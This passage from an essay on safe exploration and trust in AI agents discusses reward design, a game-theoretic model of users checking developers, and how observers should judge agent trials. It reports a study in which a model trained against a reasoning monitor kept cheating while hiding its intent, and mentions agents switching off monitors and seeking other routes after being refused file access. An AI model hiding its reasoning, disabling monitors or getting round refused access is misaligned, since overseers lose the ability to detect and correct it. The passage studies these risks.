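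### Safe exploration and lost trust

Research on safe exploration began with harms that occur whether or not anyone sees them, whereas a learner loses trust over a trial only if someone finds out about it. In a 2015 survey, García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning into methods that build risk into the learner's objective and methods that steer its trials away from danger, for example with advice from a teacher. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

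A designer could treat lost trust as one more harm and limit how much of it a learner may cause. Li and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, did something similar by making reputation 60% of each agent's reward. Their agents could not hide anything, but an agent able to hide can avoid losing trust either by behaving better or by being seen less.

Vaid describes evidence that language models can learn to hide their intent. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent in its reasoning. Research on career concerns had left open whether punishment would push agents to explore in secret. This result partly supports the idea that it would, since the model learned to hide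 its intent but did not learn to hide the cheating itself.

OpenAI has instead limited what its models can reach when they try things during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. According to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026), the models work with a stored version of the web. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company cited current limits in alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure.

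This measure protects outsiders without anyone first having to determine why an agent acted as it did. It has the same weakness as other private trials, because a stored website can't respond as its owner would. And if a grader rewards a model for getting around barriers offline, the model will still have that tendency on the real internet. Forlini reports that OpenAI has also improved its grading and now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation for misalignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

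### Trusting or checking

Users can't inspect an agent's training, but they can check some of its work. *Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, and models how users and developers adapt to each other. In this model, users judge the developer, who supplies either safe or unsafe systems. Judging the developer is a reasonable simplification when all copies of an AI model share a disposition.

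Users in the model can adopt the system in every round, never adopt it, or pay to check it and stop using it if it proves unsafe. After three safe rounds in a row, some of those who check start checking only one round in four. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, these users make 4.75 checks on average instead of ten.

In the main runs, a developer earns 4 points a round from each user who adopts its system. Making the system safe takes 0.5 of that, leaving 3.5. An unsafe developer loses only 0.1, as a penalty, so it earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks. From a user who checks, it earns 3.9 in the first round and nothing in the other nine, or 0.39 on average. If every user is willing to try the system, a safe developer earns more as long as more than about 11% of users check, so the rest can rely on that minority.

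Each user would rather leave the checking to others. Bashir and colleagues simulated a very large population in which successful strategies spread. When users lost very few points by checking, developers kept their systems safe. When each check took away 0.5 points, users stopped checking once developers had become safe, developers then became unsafe, and the cycle repeated. At 1 point per check, users eventually abandoned the technology. If the penalty is larger than what developers give up to be safe, safe systems and universal adoption can last without this pressure.

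More exploration helped safe development survive in this model. When each check took 2 points off a user's payoff, safe development died out if Q-learning users and developers explored 1% of the time, but 56% of developers remained safe if they explored 10% of the time. One likely reason is that three of the users' five strategies involve checking, so random choice alone keeps at least 6% of users on one of them, about half the share needed to make safe development worthwhile.

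The model doesn't show how users should respond to a lapse, because its developers are either always safe or always unsafe. Real systems can change with an update. If one became unsafe just after a user had relaxed to checking one round in four, the user would rely on it for four rounds on average before noticing. Checks in the model also always reveal the truth, but users can't assume that if agents sometimes switch off the monitors.

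### Excusing too much or too little

If an observer excuses an agent's bad disposition as exploration, the disposition remains in every copy of the agent. The behavior can then recur wherever the same situation arises, and other agents may adopt it too if a system has accepted the result. An agent that disguises defection as exploration benefits from the same leniency.

Condemning a harmless trial does harm that is easier to overlook. Agents are useful largely because they try something else when their first attempt fails, and a model that learned to give up at every obstacle would be safe but not very helpful. If developers expect the public to treat each disclosed incident as proof of an agent's bad character, they also have a reason to disclose fewer, much as the honest mechanic had a reason to avoid necessary engine repairs.

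An observer can reduce the harm from both kinds of error by deciding whether to restrict an agent separately from judging its character. Suppose that restricting a harmless agent does 1 unit of harm and leaving a harmful one unrestricted does 20. Restricting the agent is then better whenever the chance that it has a harmful disposition is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. An observer can therefore think an agent is probably harmless and still be right to restrict it, as long as the restriction ends if an investigation clears the agent.

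In the monitoring incidents, for example, OpenAI can make its monitors harder to switch off without first knowing why its agents weakened them, and it says it is working on both the safeguards and the explanation. Leniency is easier to justify when an agent tries a different program to open a file it has permission to read. If the agent looks for another way to open a file after the owner has refused access, the observer should expect its copies to do the same, even if the behavior began as a random trial in training.
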